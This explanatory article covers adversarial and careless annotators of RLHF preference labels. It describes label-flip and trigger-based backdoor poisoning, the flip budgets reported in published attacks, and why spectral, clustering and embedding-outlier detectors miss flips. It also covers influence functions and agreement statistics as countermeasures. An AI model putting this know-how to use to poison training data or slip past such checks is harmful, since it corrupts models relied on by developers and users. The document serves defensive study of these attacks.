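# Detecting adversarial preference annotators from agreement, directional bias and labelling speed

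## What are preference judgments, and how can an annotator corrupt them?

Developers train chatbots and other AI language models partly on human preferences. A paid worker, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Each of these judgments is called a preference label. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more responses like the ones annotators chose. This stage of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Asking which of two items is better, instead of scoring each alone, is known more generally as comparative judgment. Examiners also use it to grade essays, and public leaderboards use it to rank AI models.

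Preference training depends on annotators honestly reporting which response they think is better. An adversarial annotator chooses labels in order to change what the model learns, and can do so by deliberately picking the worse response. The text of the training data won't show this, because the annotator wrote none of it. A careless annotator answers without reading, either at random or by a fixed habit, and isn't trying to influence the model. The evidence for either is in the pattern of choices: how often the annotator agrees with others, which way the choices lean, and how quickly they are made.

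### One judgment as a record

Here is an invented record of a single judgment, with the fields that an investigator would want.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? |
| Response A (from model X) | Three or four days, if it went in soon after cooking. |
| Response B (from model Y) | Two weeks is fine as long as it smells normal. |
| Screen positions | B on the left, A on the right |
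| Annotator | Account 4417 |
| Time | 38 seconds from display to click |
| Choice | Right, so A |

In a careful set-up, the annotator sees the two texts without the model names, and the software shuffles the sides so that neither model's text is always on the left.

Training needs much less information than this. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) represents each comparison as four items: a prompt, two responses, and a sign that is +1 if the annotator preferred the first response and −1 if the second. This format omits the account, side and time. A developer can still train a model on the data, but nobody can audit the annotators afterwards, because nothing links choices made by the same person.

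A label flip leaves the texts unchanged but reverses the sign, so the record marks the other response as better. In the rice example, the prompt and both answers would stay the same, but the model would learn that two weeks is the better advice. Yang and colleagues contrast flips with data injection, in which an attacker adds new examples to the dataset. An annotator who knowingly clicks on the worse response has the same effect as a flip, but never gave a correct label for that pair, so an investigator has no original label to compare with.

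### From choices to a trained model

People disagree about pairs, so a developer needs some way to get from scattered choices to a score for each response. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that item *i* beats item *j* is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the probability of choosing A as 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. About 73 annotators in 100 should therefore choose A, and the 27 who choose B need not have done anything wrong. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference.

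In practice the developer has the recorded choices and must infer the scores. A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The developer adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the recorded choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. The less probable label also changes the scores more, so when the network already scores the better response higher, a flipped label changes it more than a correct one does. The finished reward model then scores new responses from the language model, which is trained further to make high-scoring responses more likely.

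Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. It scores a response by dividing the probability that the model in training assigns it by the probability that a fixed reference model assigns it, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by a constant. DPO applies the same logistic penalty to the difference between the two responses' scores. In both methods, the label only determines which response should score higher, so reversing it makes the pair push the model in the opposite direction.

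### Five behaviours and their traces

Bad labels come from different behaviours, and simple arithmetic shows what pattern each should leave in the data. The agreement rate is the share of an annotator's judgments that match those of others on the same pairs. Suppose an honest annotator matches the majority on 75% of pairs, the software shuffles which side each response appears on, and 5% of all pairs involve some target, such as one company's model or one political topic. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

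| Behaviour | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement on target pairs | Left-hand choices | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 75% | 75% | About 50% | Time to read |
| Random answering | 50% | 50% | About 50% | Often fast |
| Always clicking left | 50% | 50% | 100% | Often fast |
| Reversing every judgment | 25% | 25% | About 50% | Time to read |
| Reversing only on the target | 72.5% | 25% | About 50% | Time to read |

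Neither random answering nor constant left-clicking carries any information about the responses, so both end at 50%. Counting how often the annotator chose each side tells them apart. Position bias, a tendency to choose the left or right response regardless of its content, is about the easiest pattern to find if someone recorded the screen positions.

To reverse every judgment reliably, an annotator has to read both responses and work out which is better, so their pace looks like an honest annotator's. Their agreement rate falls well below 50%, which inattention would not produce over a long run of pairs.

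An annotator who reverses only judgments on a chosen target is much harder to detect. Overall agreement drops by 2.5 percentage points, which ordinary variation between honest people could easily hide. The annotator's target bias, a tendency to favour or reject a particular model, topic or kind of answer, appears only when an investigator sorts the pairs by the relevant attribute and looks at each group separately. The investigator therefore has to work out which attribute to sort by.

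The table leaves out accounts that act together, because detecting them requires comparing annotators with one another. Each account may reverse only a few labels and look ordinary on every measure. But the accounts agree with one another too often on the target pairs, and they may also start and stop work together. If three of the five annotators judging each pair belong to the group, they form the majority, and the agreement rate makes the two honest annotators look like the outliers.

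### Why carelessness, sabotage and honest dissent look alike

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes random noise, which comes from annotation errors, limited expertise and other innocent causes, from labels that an adversary flips on purpose. These causes are distinct, but a label records only the annotator's choice, so different causes can produce the same statistics.

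On the assumptions above, someone who deliberately reverses half of all judgments matches the majority on 50% of pairs, the same rate as someone who tosses a coin. A worker who misreads the instructions and always marks the worse response looks the same in the data as a saboteur who reverses every judgment. When there is little data, chance can also make random clicking look like partial reversal. A random clicker who shares only 20 pairs with other annotators will match them on seven or fewer (35%) about 13% of the time.

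Working conditions can also make honest annotators look adversarial. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes The Guardian's account of a rater of Google's AI products, employed through the contractor GlobalLogic, who was under pressure to complete dozens of tasks a day within 10 minutes each. An annotator who skims to meet such a quota will produce quick, unreliable labels without any ill will. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically. If so, a tired but honest annotator could develop a directional bias, the same sign an investigator would look for in a dishonest one.

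Many pairs have no right answer. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, one user likes a detailed reply that another finds too long, and a cautious reply suits a question about safety better than it suits small talk. Judgments also vary with culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the interface. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many responses are not preferences at all, because people with no settled view on a question will make up an answer on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency was systematic and directional. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators who look unusual can therefore change what a model learns, and a developer who does it carelessly could cause some of the same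 damage as a saboteur.

### Spam and the trade in accounts

The best-known public case of bad annotation concerns Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta holds a 49% stake. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale's contractors produced training data for Google, and Landymore summarises its findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT, which the documents called spam. The work was meant for experts in the relevant fields, but former workers described almost no vetting. One former manager recalled that colleagues had "dumped 800 spammers" into a single team. Many spammers still got paid, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

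Scale's spokesperson called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company removed spam before anything reached customers. Inc. did not establish otherwise. In a passage that *AI Management* (2025) quotes, the magazine only asked whether unqualified workers had degraded Google's data. The spam was also written work, not pairwise choices. Someone who pastes in gibberish for money seems likely to click through comparisons just as carelessly, but the reports do not show this. They describe careless work for pay on a large scale, with no sign that anyone wanted to change the model.

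A worker can also get onto such a platform under someone else's name by using the black market in accounts. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale. One dealer asked for a Spanish resident's phone number and identity papers to open an account, and claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work each day. Other account holders rent theirs out and split the pay. A worker in Kenya reported keeping half the earnings of a Canadian account. Another contact, who managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of the team's accounts. These claims come from people with something to sell, and one dealer took the reporters' money and delivered nothing. The evidence that the market exists is stronger. A Business Insider investigation, quoted in Briefly's *AI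 training is booming*, counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters raised the matter.

This is a serious problem for per-annotator statistics. If four people share an account, its agreement rate averages over all four, so one bad worker can hide among three good ones. A manager with 40 accounts can cast what look like 40 independent votes, which makes a coordinated attack possible. But the usual motive for buying an account is wages, so the trade itself isn't evidence of an attack. Wages also give buyers a reason to do passable work, since poor quality gets accounts suspended, as the worker with the Canadian account told AlgorithmWatch.

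Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it watches for fraud with "real-time behavioral signals". In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with European regulators over Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers. The complaints, seen by Reuters and summarised in *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale rejects the allegations and says contributors agree to practices it discloses. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

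### Is there a confirmed case of sabotage?

Public reporting up to December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of an annotator corrupting a model by choosing preference labels in bad faith. People do, however, try to damage AI models through training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a public campaign, reportedly run by employees of large US AI companies, that supplies website owners with faulty code for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. But the campaign works through text, which a developer can inspect, rather than through preference labels.

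The nearest thing to a case of sabotage is an anonymous contractor's confession in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, admitted sometimes choosing the worst responses to sabotage training, but doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating. Cox names no company or model that suffered, and the confession rests on the contractor's word. It is still useful because it shows that one person can be both careless and a saboteur under the same account. The contractor said "I either pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or pick the worst output on purpose. Someone who split the work evenly between random choices and deliberately bad ones would match the majority on 37.5% of pairs under the assumptions used earlier, which is below chance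 but well short of a full reversal.

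## How few corrupted labels matter, and why do ordinary poisoning detectors miss them?

The effect of flipped labels depends on where they fall as well as on how many there are. Suppose that honest annotators choose response A with probability *q*, and that an attacker flips a random share *ε* of all labels. The share of recorded labels favouring A becomes

$$q' = q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\varepsilon$$

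For a pair whose scores differ by 1, *q* is 0.73. If the attacker flips 5% of labels, *q′* is 0.71, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels estimates the difference as 0.89 instead of 1. At 25%, the estimate drops to 0.47. The model scores response B higher only if the attacker flips more than half of the labels.

If the attacker instead flips every label on a topic that makes up 5% of the pairs, the total is again 5%, but the estimated difference on that topic is −1, a complete reversal. Neural networks generalise from one pair to another, so their behaviour is less clear-cut, but published attacks show much the same contrast. An attacker has to corrupt a large share of the labels to make a model worse overall, but only a small share to hit a narrow target.

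### Broad changes

Making a model generally harmful by flipping preference labels alone requires flipping a large share of them. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, three open models of about 7 billion parameters each. They trained on 42,537 comparisons from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had picked the less harmful response. They had to flip about 25% of the labels to make the models generally harmful, even when they chose the labels with the most influence on training. When they chose labels at random, they had to flip 50%. They call 25% impractical in a real setting.

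Changing a model's style takes fewer flipped labels. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to make a model's answers longer, which raises costs because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). They flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, always in favour of the longer response, and used the result to train LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than a cleanly trained one on 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. When they instead picked the 5% at random from pairs where the shorter response had won, the poisoned model gave the longer answer on 57% of prompts. Flipping 1% of labels failed, and 3% was the smallest share that worked.

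The attack lowered the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer response from 69.9% to 69.0%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably notice nothing. But the researchers chose which labels to flip using a reward model trained on clean labels, which they admit would be hard to obtain in practice.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, started from Wang and colleagues' 5% attack and searched for a smaller set of flips that would train nearly the same reward model. On a version of Anthropic's dataset with 160,800 comparisons, they needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, depending on the model, which lowers the share of flipped labels to between 3.5% and 4%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with 73,907 comparisons, they needed 8% to 13% fewer.

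The reduced version of the attack was sometimes weaker. On Anthropic's data, the full attack made answers from the small model Phi-3.5-mini 55% longer, while the reduced version made them 27% longer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reduced version worked about as well as the full attack, or better.

The attacker can reduce the number of flips because labels are redundant. A reward model of this size represents each response with a few thousand numbers. When the dataset has many more comparisons than that, different sets of flips can produce almost the same scores, so the attacker can look for the smallest set. Kusaka and colleagues found no reduction on a dataset of only 3,820 comparisons.

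### Narrow targets and triggers

The lowest budget in the study by Pathmanathan and colleagues, 0.5% or about 212 comparisons, comes from a different kind of attack, a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular piece of text, called a trigger. The researchers added a trigger to some prompts and flipped the labels on those examples. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. With 0.5% of examples poisoned, the average after five passes through the data was 3.4 when the examples were carefully chosen and 2.3 when they were random. With 4% poisoned, the averages were 4.2 and 3.4.

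The 0.5% figure applies to people who can edit the data, or to annotators who also write their own prompts. It doesn't apply to a dishonest annotator who only picks the better of two responses, because they can't add a trigger to the prompt.

A trigger can, however, be something the prompts already contain. Wang and colleagues used questions beginning with "How" as the trigger and changed none of the text. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one on 70% of those questions and on 54% of other prompts. This separation is far from perfect, but an annotator could produce it through labels alone.

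Swapping a small share of preference labels can also corrupt narrow targets in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) mainly study an attack that alters images, but for comparison they also ran one that swaps the preferred and rejected responses. With swapped pairs equal to 2% of the clean data, Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, called a red traffic light green in 98.5% of test images and identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in 83.8%. At 5%, it called red cars blue in 64% of test images. The model still described real green lights correctly 97% of the time.

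The clean data held 12,283 comparisons, so 2% is only about 246. The clean comparisons consisted of image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about objects, so probably few honest labels counteracted the false ones on traffic lights. If so, the attack amounted to flipping nearly every label on that topic. The researchers also added the poisoned pairs themselves, whereas an annotator would have to wait for such images to turn up.

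All of these experiments used small open models, and it isn't clear how the budgets change with model size. In Jian and Yang's image-altering attack, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was easier to corrupt on traffic lights, but the 8-billion-parameter version was easier to corrupt on cars.

### How many labels is that for one person?

Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of flips that could produce a given model. They studied DPO on a simple model that scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed text features. Each flip then shifts the gradient, meaning the direction in which training moves the weights, by a fixed and limited amount. An attacker who wants to move the model further therefore needs more flips. The minimum is

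$$\text{flips} \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where *g* is the gradient that the honest labels produce at the attacker's chosen model, pulling it back towards the honest result, and *β* is the constant in DPO's score.

The researchers tested the method on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and flipping 7 labels moved the trained model close to the target. This 14% is weak evidence about real language models. They chose the number 7 and built the target from those flips, so the test shows that an attacker can recover a damaging set that is known to exist.

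They also summarise a theoretical result by Nika and others (2025) that seems more reassuring. It finds that attackers who add new comparisons must add a number of poisoned pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset. This conflicts less with the experiments than it seems to, because any fixed percentage, including 0.5%, also means more pairs in a larger dataset. Under its assumptions, the result rules out a fixed handful of bad pairs that would corrupt a dataset of any size. In the flipping experiments, the larger dataset also needed more flips. For Phi-3.5-mini, the attack by Kusaka and colleagues that needs fewer flips works out at about 3,200 on PKU-SafeRLHF and about 5,600 on the larger Anthropic dataset.

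At 38 seconds per judgment, the time in the rice example, 5,600 judgments take about 59 hours, which one person could easily do. Getting access to the right pairs is harder. The researchers picked their flips from the whole dataset, but an annotator can flip only the pairs that arrive in the queue. Someone who judges 1% of the pairs can't corrupt more than 1% of the labels, and if several people judge each pair, the attacker also has to outvote them. To reach 3% across a large dataset, an attacker would need an unusually large share of the work or a group of accounts. One person could manage an attack on a narrow target if enough of the right pairs come up.

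### What feature-based detectors measure

Most poisoning detectors come from work on image classifiers, where an attacker typically adds a small pattern to some images and labels them with the wrong class. A neural network converts each example into a long list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. Feature-based detectors look for examples with unusual representations.

The spectral signature method does this in four steps:

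1. Run every training example through the trained network and record the output *h* of its last layer.
2. Subtract the average output, and find the direction *v* along which the outputs vary most.
3. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

$$\text{score}_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

4. Remove the few percent of examples with the highest scores.

The method assumes that poisoned examples lie far out along *v*. This is often true in image classifiers, because the added pattern predicts the wrong class so well that the network amplifies it in its later layers.

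Activation clustering divides the representations of all examples with the same label into two groups and treats a small, distinct group as suspicious. It assumes that the network processes a real stop sign differently from a doctored speed-limit sign labelled "stop". Preference labels don't fit this method well. When software shuffles the order of the responses, the label "the first one is better" doesn't describe their content, so the honest examples with that label have no shared features that would distinguish them from corrupted ones.

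Embedding outlier methods measure how far an example is from a set of trusted ones. One option is the distance to its *k*-th nearest trusted neighbour. Another is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here *μ* is the average of the trusted representations and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by this variation makes a deviation count for less in a feature that normally varies a lot.

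### Why a label flip escapes them

A preference record contains a prompt *x*, responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, a label *z* and an annotator *a*. If the software assigns pairs to annotators at random, the probability of a record from a given annotator splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, z \mid a) = P(x, y_1, y_2)\; P(z \mid x, y_1, y_2, a)$$

Flipping a label changes the annotator's label but leaves the texts unchanged. A detector that computes its score from the texts alone therefore gives the same score before and after the flip, however well it represents language.

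The table shows this for the rice question and for a pair of birthday messages of nearly equal quality. All the numbers are invented.

| Record | Recorded winner | Outlier score from the texts | Chance that an honest annotator gives this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, clean | Three or four days | 1.2 | 95% |
| Rice, flipped | Two weeks | 1.2 | 5% |
| Birthday message, clean | First message | 0.8 | 52% |
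| Birthday message, flipped | Second message | 0.8 | 48% |

The outlier score doesn't help detect either flip. An investigator with some idea of what honest annotators would choose can spot the flip on the rice question from the last column. That column shows little sign of the flip on the birthday messages, which could be detected only from the same annotator's choices on many other pairs.

If an attacker concentrates on one topic, a text-based method can find all the pairs on that topic but can't identify which of them have the wrong label.

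Some detectors do use the label indirectly. The simplest removes examples with a high training loss, the penalty for an improbable label. A flipped label often has a high loss, but so does an honest minority opinion. If an attacker flips 50 of 1,000 labels on pairs whose scores differ by 1, about 255 of the 950 honest labels and 37 of the flipped ones will favour the lower-scoring response. Removing every label for the lower-scoring response would therefore remove about 292 labels, of which only one in eight is a flip.

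### Tests on preference data

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried spectral filtering, gradient clustering and loss filtering on preference datasets in which they had poisoned 5% of the examples. Spectral filtering failed even after the model had learned a backdoor. The argument about flips wouldn't predict this failure, because the poisoned prompts contained a trigger that the detector could have found in the text. The poisoned examples didn't separate from the rest the way they do in image classifiers.

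Gradient clustering groups examples by how each would change the model's weights, and discards small, isolated groups. The groups made up mostly of poisoned examples had one to five members, so discarding them would have made almost no difference.

Removing the 10% of examples with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of them when the researchers had poisoned the most influential examples, perhaps because the model had already learned those examples so well that it gave their labels a high probability. The low-loss filter did poorly when the researchers chose examples at random, and a developer wouldn't know in advance whether to remove high-loss or low-loss examples.

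Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested label flips more directly in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a separate experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response, the one that flattered or agreed with the user. They meant the flips to imitate biased annotators, but a deliberate attacker with the same preferences would produce the same labels.

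The researchers then scored each example by its Mahalanobis distance and its nearest-neighbour distance from trusted examples. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the distance methods reached only about 0.6, even though two choices in the test favoured them. The researchers always listed the winner's features before the loser's, so flipping a label changed the input, and they reported the result from whichever layer of the network did best.

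### When new text gives an attacker away

Feature-based detection is more likely to work when the attacker has to write new text, because that changes the first factor in the equation above. A repeated phrase, a template or a block of gibberish gives the injected examples something in common that honest examples lack. An embedding outlier method ought to catch the kind of gibberish that contributors submitted to Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier attack on RLHF inserted the rare string "cf" into prompts, and that such an unusual word could make the poisoned data easy to detect.

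For pairwise judgments, the developer can also use a simpler check. It supplied the prompts and responses, so it can find any edits by comparing each returned record with the one it sent out. Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking the integrity of prompts, since an attacker who can't add a trigger can only flip labels, which requires many more corrupted labels.

Injected material can still be too subtle for a feature-based detector. The main attack by Jian and Yang faintly alters some images and leaves every preference label correct. They mixed clean and altered images, computed representations with CLIP, a standard image model, and applied three outlier filters. When each filter removed 10% of the images, the best result was 12.9% of the altered ones caught, compared with 10% for removing images at random. Two of the filters caught less than 1%, possibly because the altered images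 were all of similar scenes and looked more typical than the rest. This shows that changing an input doesn't guarantee an unusual representation, though the experiment didn't test flipped labels.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are a middle case. Like feature-based detectors, they give a score to each training example, but the score depends on the label. They estimate how the model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons would change if training gave one label slightly more weight:

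$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell_i$$

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the penalty for label *i*, ∇L is the gradient of the total penalty on the trusted comparisons, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive score means the label makes the model worse at predicting the trusted judgments.

Flipping a label reverses the direction of its gradient ∇ℓᵢ, and so the sign of its influence score. If the model gives the original winner a probability *p*, and nothing else changes, the flip multiplies the label's influence by −*p*/(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.73 the factor is −2.7, so a mildly helpful label does almost three times as much harm after the flip as it did good before.

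In experiments by Min and colleagues, influence functions detected labels flipped to favour longer responses with an AUC of 0.80, and labels flipped to favour sycophantic ones with an AUC of 0.71. At the same false-alarm rate, they also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did by judging which response was more helpful, although newer models might do better.

The researchers then applied the method to Anthropic's original labels, with no artificial flips. They took the 100 labels that scored as most harmful when the trusted set favoured concise answers, and asked people to check them. The reviewers judged 47 to be wrong, 38 to be right and 15 to be ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. The method therefore finds errors more than three times as often as random checking, so it is useful for deciding which labels to review. It would be a poor basis for automatic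 deletion, since more than half of the labels it flagged weren't errors. The 47 errors don't suggest an attack, because annotators who assume that a longer answer must be more helpful would produce the same result.

Another experiment simulated an expert and a non-expert annotator who saw the same responses but gave different weight to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their labels initially matched on about 73% of pairs. Using influence scores to adjust the non-expert's weights improved agreement by 15.8%, while adjustments based on Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance reduced it. Distances between texts were of little use because the annotators differed only in how they judged the texts.

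The method depends heavily on the trusted comparisons. As few as 50 were enough to detect the biases in the experiments, but when the researchers took them from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62, hardly better than the distance methods. The trusted set must also suit the suspected bias. To find labels that favoured length, the researchers used comparisons in which the concise response had won. An investigator facing an unknown attacker would have to guess which comparisons to include.

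Each influence score also applies to a single label, not to an annotator. Because a random sample of 100 labels contained 13 errors, one harmful label is very weak evidence about the person who chose it. If the records include account identifiers, an investigator could average the scores for each annotator and look for accounts whose labels are consistently harmful. Min and colleagues leave settings with several annotators to future research.

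## What does an annotator's agreement with others reveal?

Influence functions require a set of trusted comparisons. An investigator without one can instead compare the annotators with one another, assuming most are honest.

### Counting agreement

Raw agreement is how often two annotators make the same choice on the pairs they both labelled. If they both labelled 200 pairs and made the same choice on 150, their raw agreement is 75%.

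Some of those matches are luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement that the two would reach if each kept the same overall mix of answers but ignored the content:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If both annotators choose the left-hand response half the time, the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.5, and 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, labelling at random gives about 0, and reversing the labels gives a negative value.

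Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every answer is the same. Two people checked 200 comparisons for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered user preferences. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But *p*ₑ was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. Neither figure shows whether the two would agree about a faulty comparison, because they found almost none.

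When several people judge each pair, an investigator can also measure how often an annotator agrees with the majority of the others. This majority should exclude the annotator's own vote, because including it inflates the agreement rate. Suppose three people judge each pair, and the two honest ones each pick the better response 75% of the time. If the majority includes the third person's vote, someone who clicks at random matches it on 69% of pairs. Someone who reverses every judgment matches it on 56%, which looks like mediocre honest work. If the investigator counts only the other two votes, on pairs where those two agree, the figures fall to 50% and 30%.

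All of these measures need pairs that more than one annotator has judged. The function *btm_fit_statistics.R*, from an R package, calculates each judge's agreement with the most common choice only for pairs with more than two judgments. It includes the judge's own choice, which inflates agreement as just described. A developer who sends every pair to a single annotator gets the most pairs for the money but can't calculate agreement.

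### What level is normal?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, write their own prompts and vote on answers from two unnamed models, so different visitors don't naturally judge the same items. To check the votes, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had graduate students act as experts and rejudge 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison.

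The visitors' votes matched the experts' on 72.8% to 83.1% of battles, depending on the expert and the weaker model. The two experts agreed with each other on 79.4% of battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 89.8% against Llama-2-13B. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the extra disagreement between visitors and experts to factual errors that visitors missed.

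These figures suggest that 75% is a reasonable norm for chatbot answers, but they describe the crowd, not any one visitor. GPT-4-Turbo was also much stronger than its opponents. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81% of the visitors' votes and 89% of one expert's. Ignoring ties, two people who favoured GPT-4-Turbo at those rates, without regard to the particular answers, would agree about 75% of the time. The visitors and that expert actually agreed 72.8% of the time. This is well above the 50% expected from random clicking, but it is little evidence that they agreed about which of GPT-4-Turbo's answers were bad.

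Normal levels of agreement differ on other tasks. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation. Three annotators who followed a fixed protocol for *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) agreed more, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.77. But in *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in conversation, raters agreed on the better response only 49% to 63% of the time. The lowest figure is about what chance would produce, though nothing suggests that either rater was careless.

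People also disagree with themselves. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged some pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

An investigator therefore needs a norm from the same task, and preferably the same topics. Agreement also depends on the options annotators are given. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers dropped one whose agreement with the others was 0.49, against 0.56 among the rest. This is weak evidence for removing someone, since one person in any group of six will have the lowest agreement. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, so an annotator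 who often calls ties could have much lower agreement even with the same preferences as the others.

### How many judgments does it take?

Suppose the norm is 75% and an annotator shares 200 pairs with others. The standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically strays by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. Most honest annotators should therefore score between 69% and 81%. A random clicker's expected 50% is eight standard errors below the norm, and a full reverser's 25% is sixteen below. Both stand out easily, and a statistical model can estimate the reversal as a property of the annotator.

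With 20 shared pairs, the standard error is almost 10 points, and the random clicker is much harder to spot. An annotator who reverses judgments only on a target that makes up 5% of pairs is harder still to find. Their expected agreement rate of 72.5% is less than one standard error below the norm on 200 pairs, and the gap would reach two standard errors only at about 1,200 pairs. The comparison also assumes that all honest annotators have the same true rate, which they don't. If their true rates vary by 3 or 4 points, 72.5% won't look unusual with any number of pairs.

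*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a leaderboard where people compare computer-generated 3D objects. The leaderboard uses a binomial test to compare each account's votes with the community consensus, and flags the account if the probability of such a large deviation is below 0.00001. The test flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. The threshold has to be strict because, with so many accounts, the usual 5% level could flag about 400 honest people by chance.

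Ebert takes the result as evidence that more than 99% of users are authentic, but most accounts had too few votes for the test to be informative. The median was 8. If honest people match the consensus 75% of the time, an honest person would dissent on all 8 votes with probability 0.25⁸, or about 0.000015. This is above the threshold, so the typical account could have opposed the consensus on every vote without being flagged. A random clicker would need nearly 70 votes to be flagged, and only 3.7% of users had cast more than 50. The 31 flagged accounts both deviated strongly and voted often, and there may be many more that did only one or the other.

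### Why difficult pairs distort the figures

An annotator's raw agreement rate depends partly on which pairs they receive, because it counts every pair equally, however close the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two honest annotators agree 91% of the time on pairs whose scores differ by 3, but only 53% of the time on pairs whose scores differ by 0.5. An honest annotator who receives mostly close pairs can therefore look like someone choosing at random.

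A dissent is also much stronger evidence on some pairs than on others. If two responses' scores differ by Δ, an annotator who reverses every judgment is *e*^Δ times as likely as an honest one to choose the lower-scoring response. This ratio is about 20 when the difference is 3 but only 1.1 when it is 0.1, so a dissent on such a close pair provides almost no evidence.

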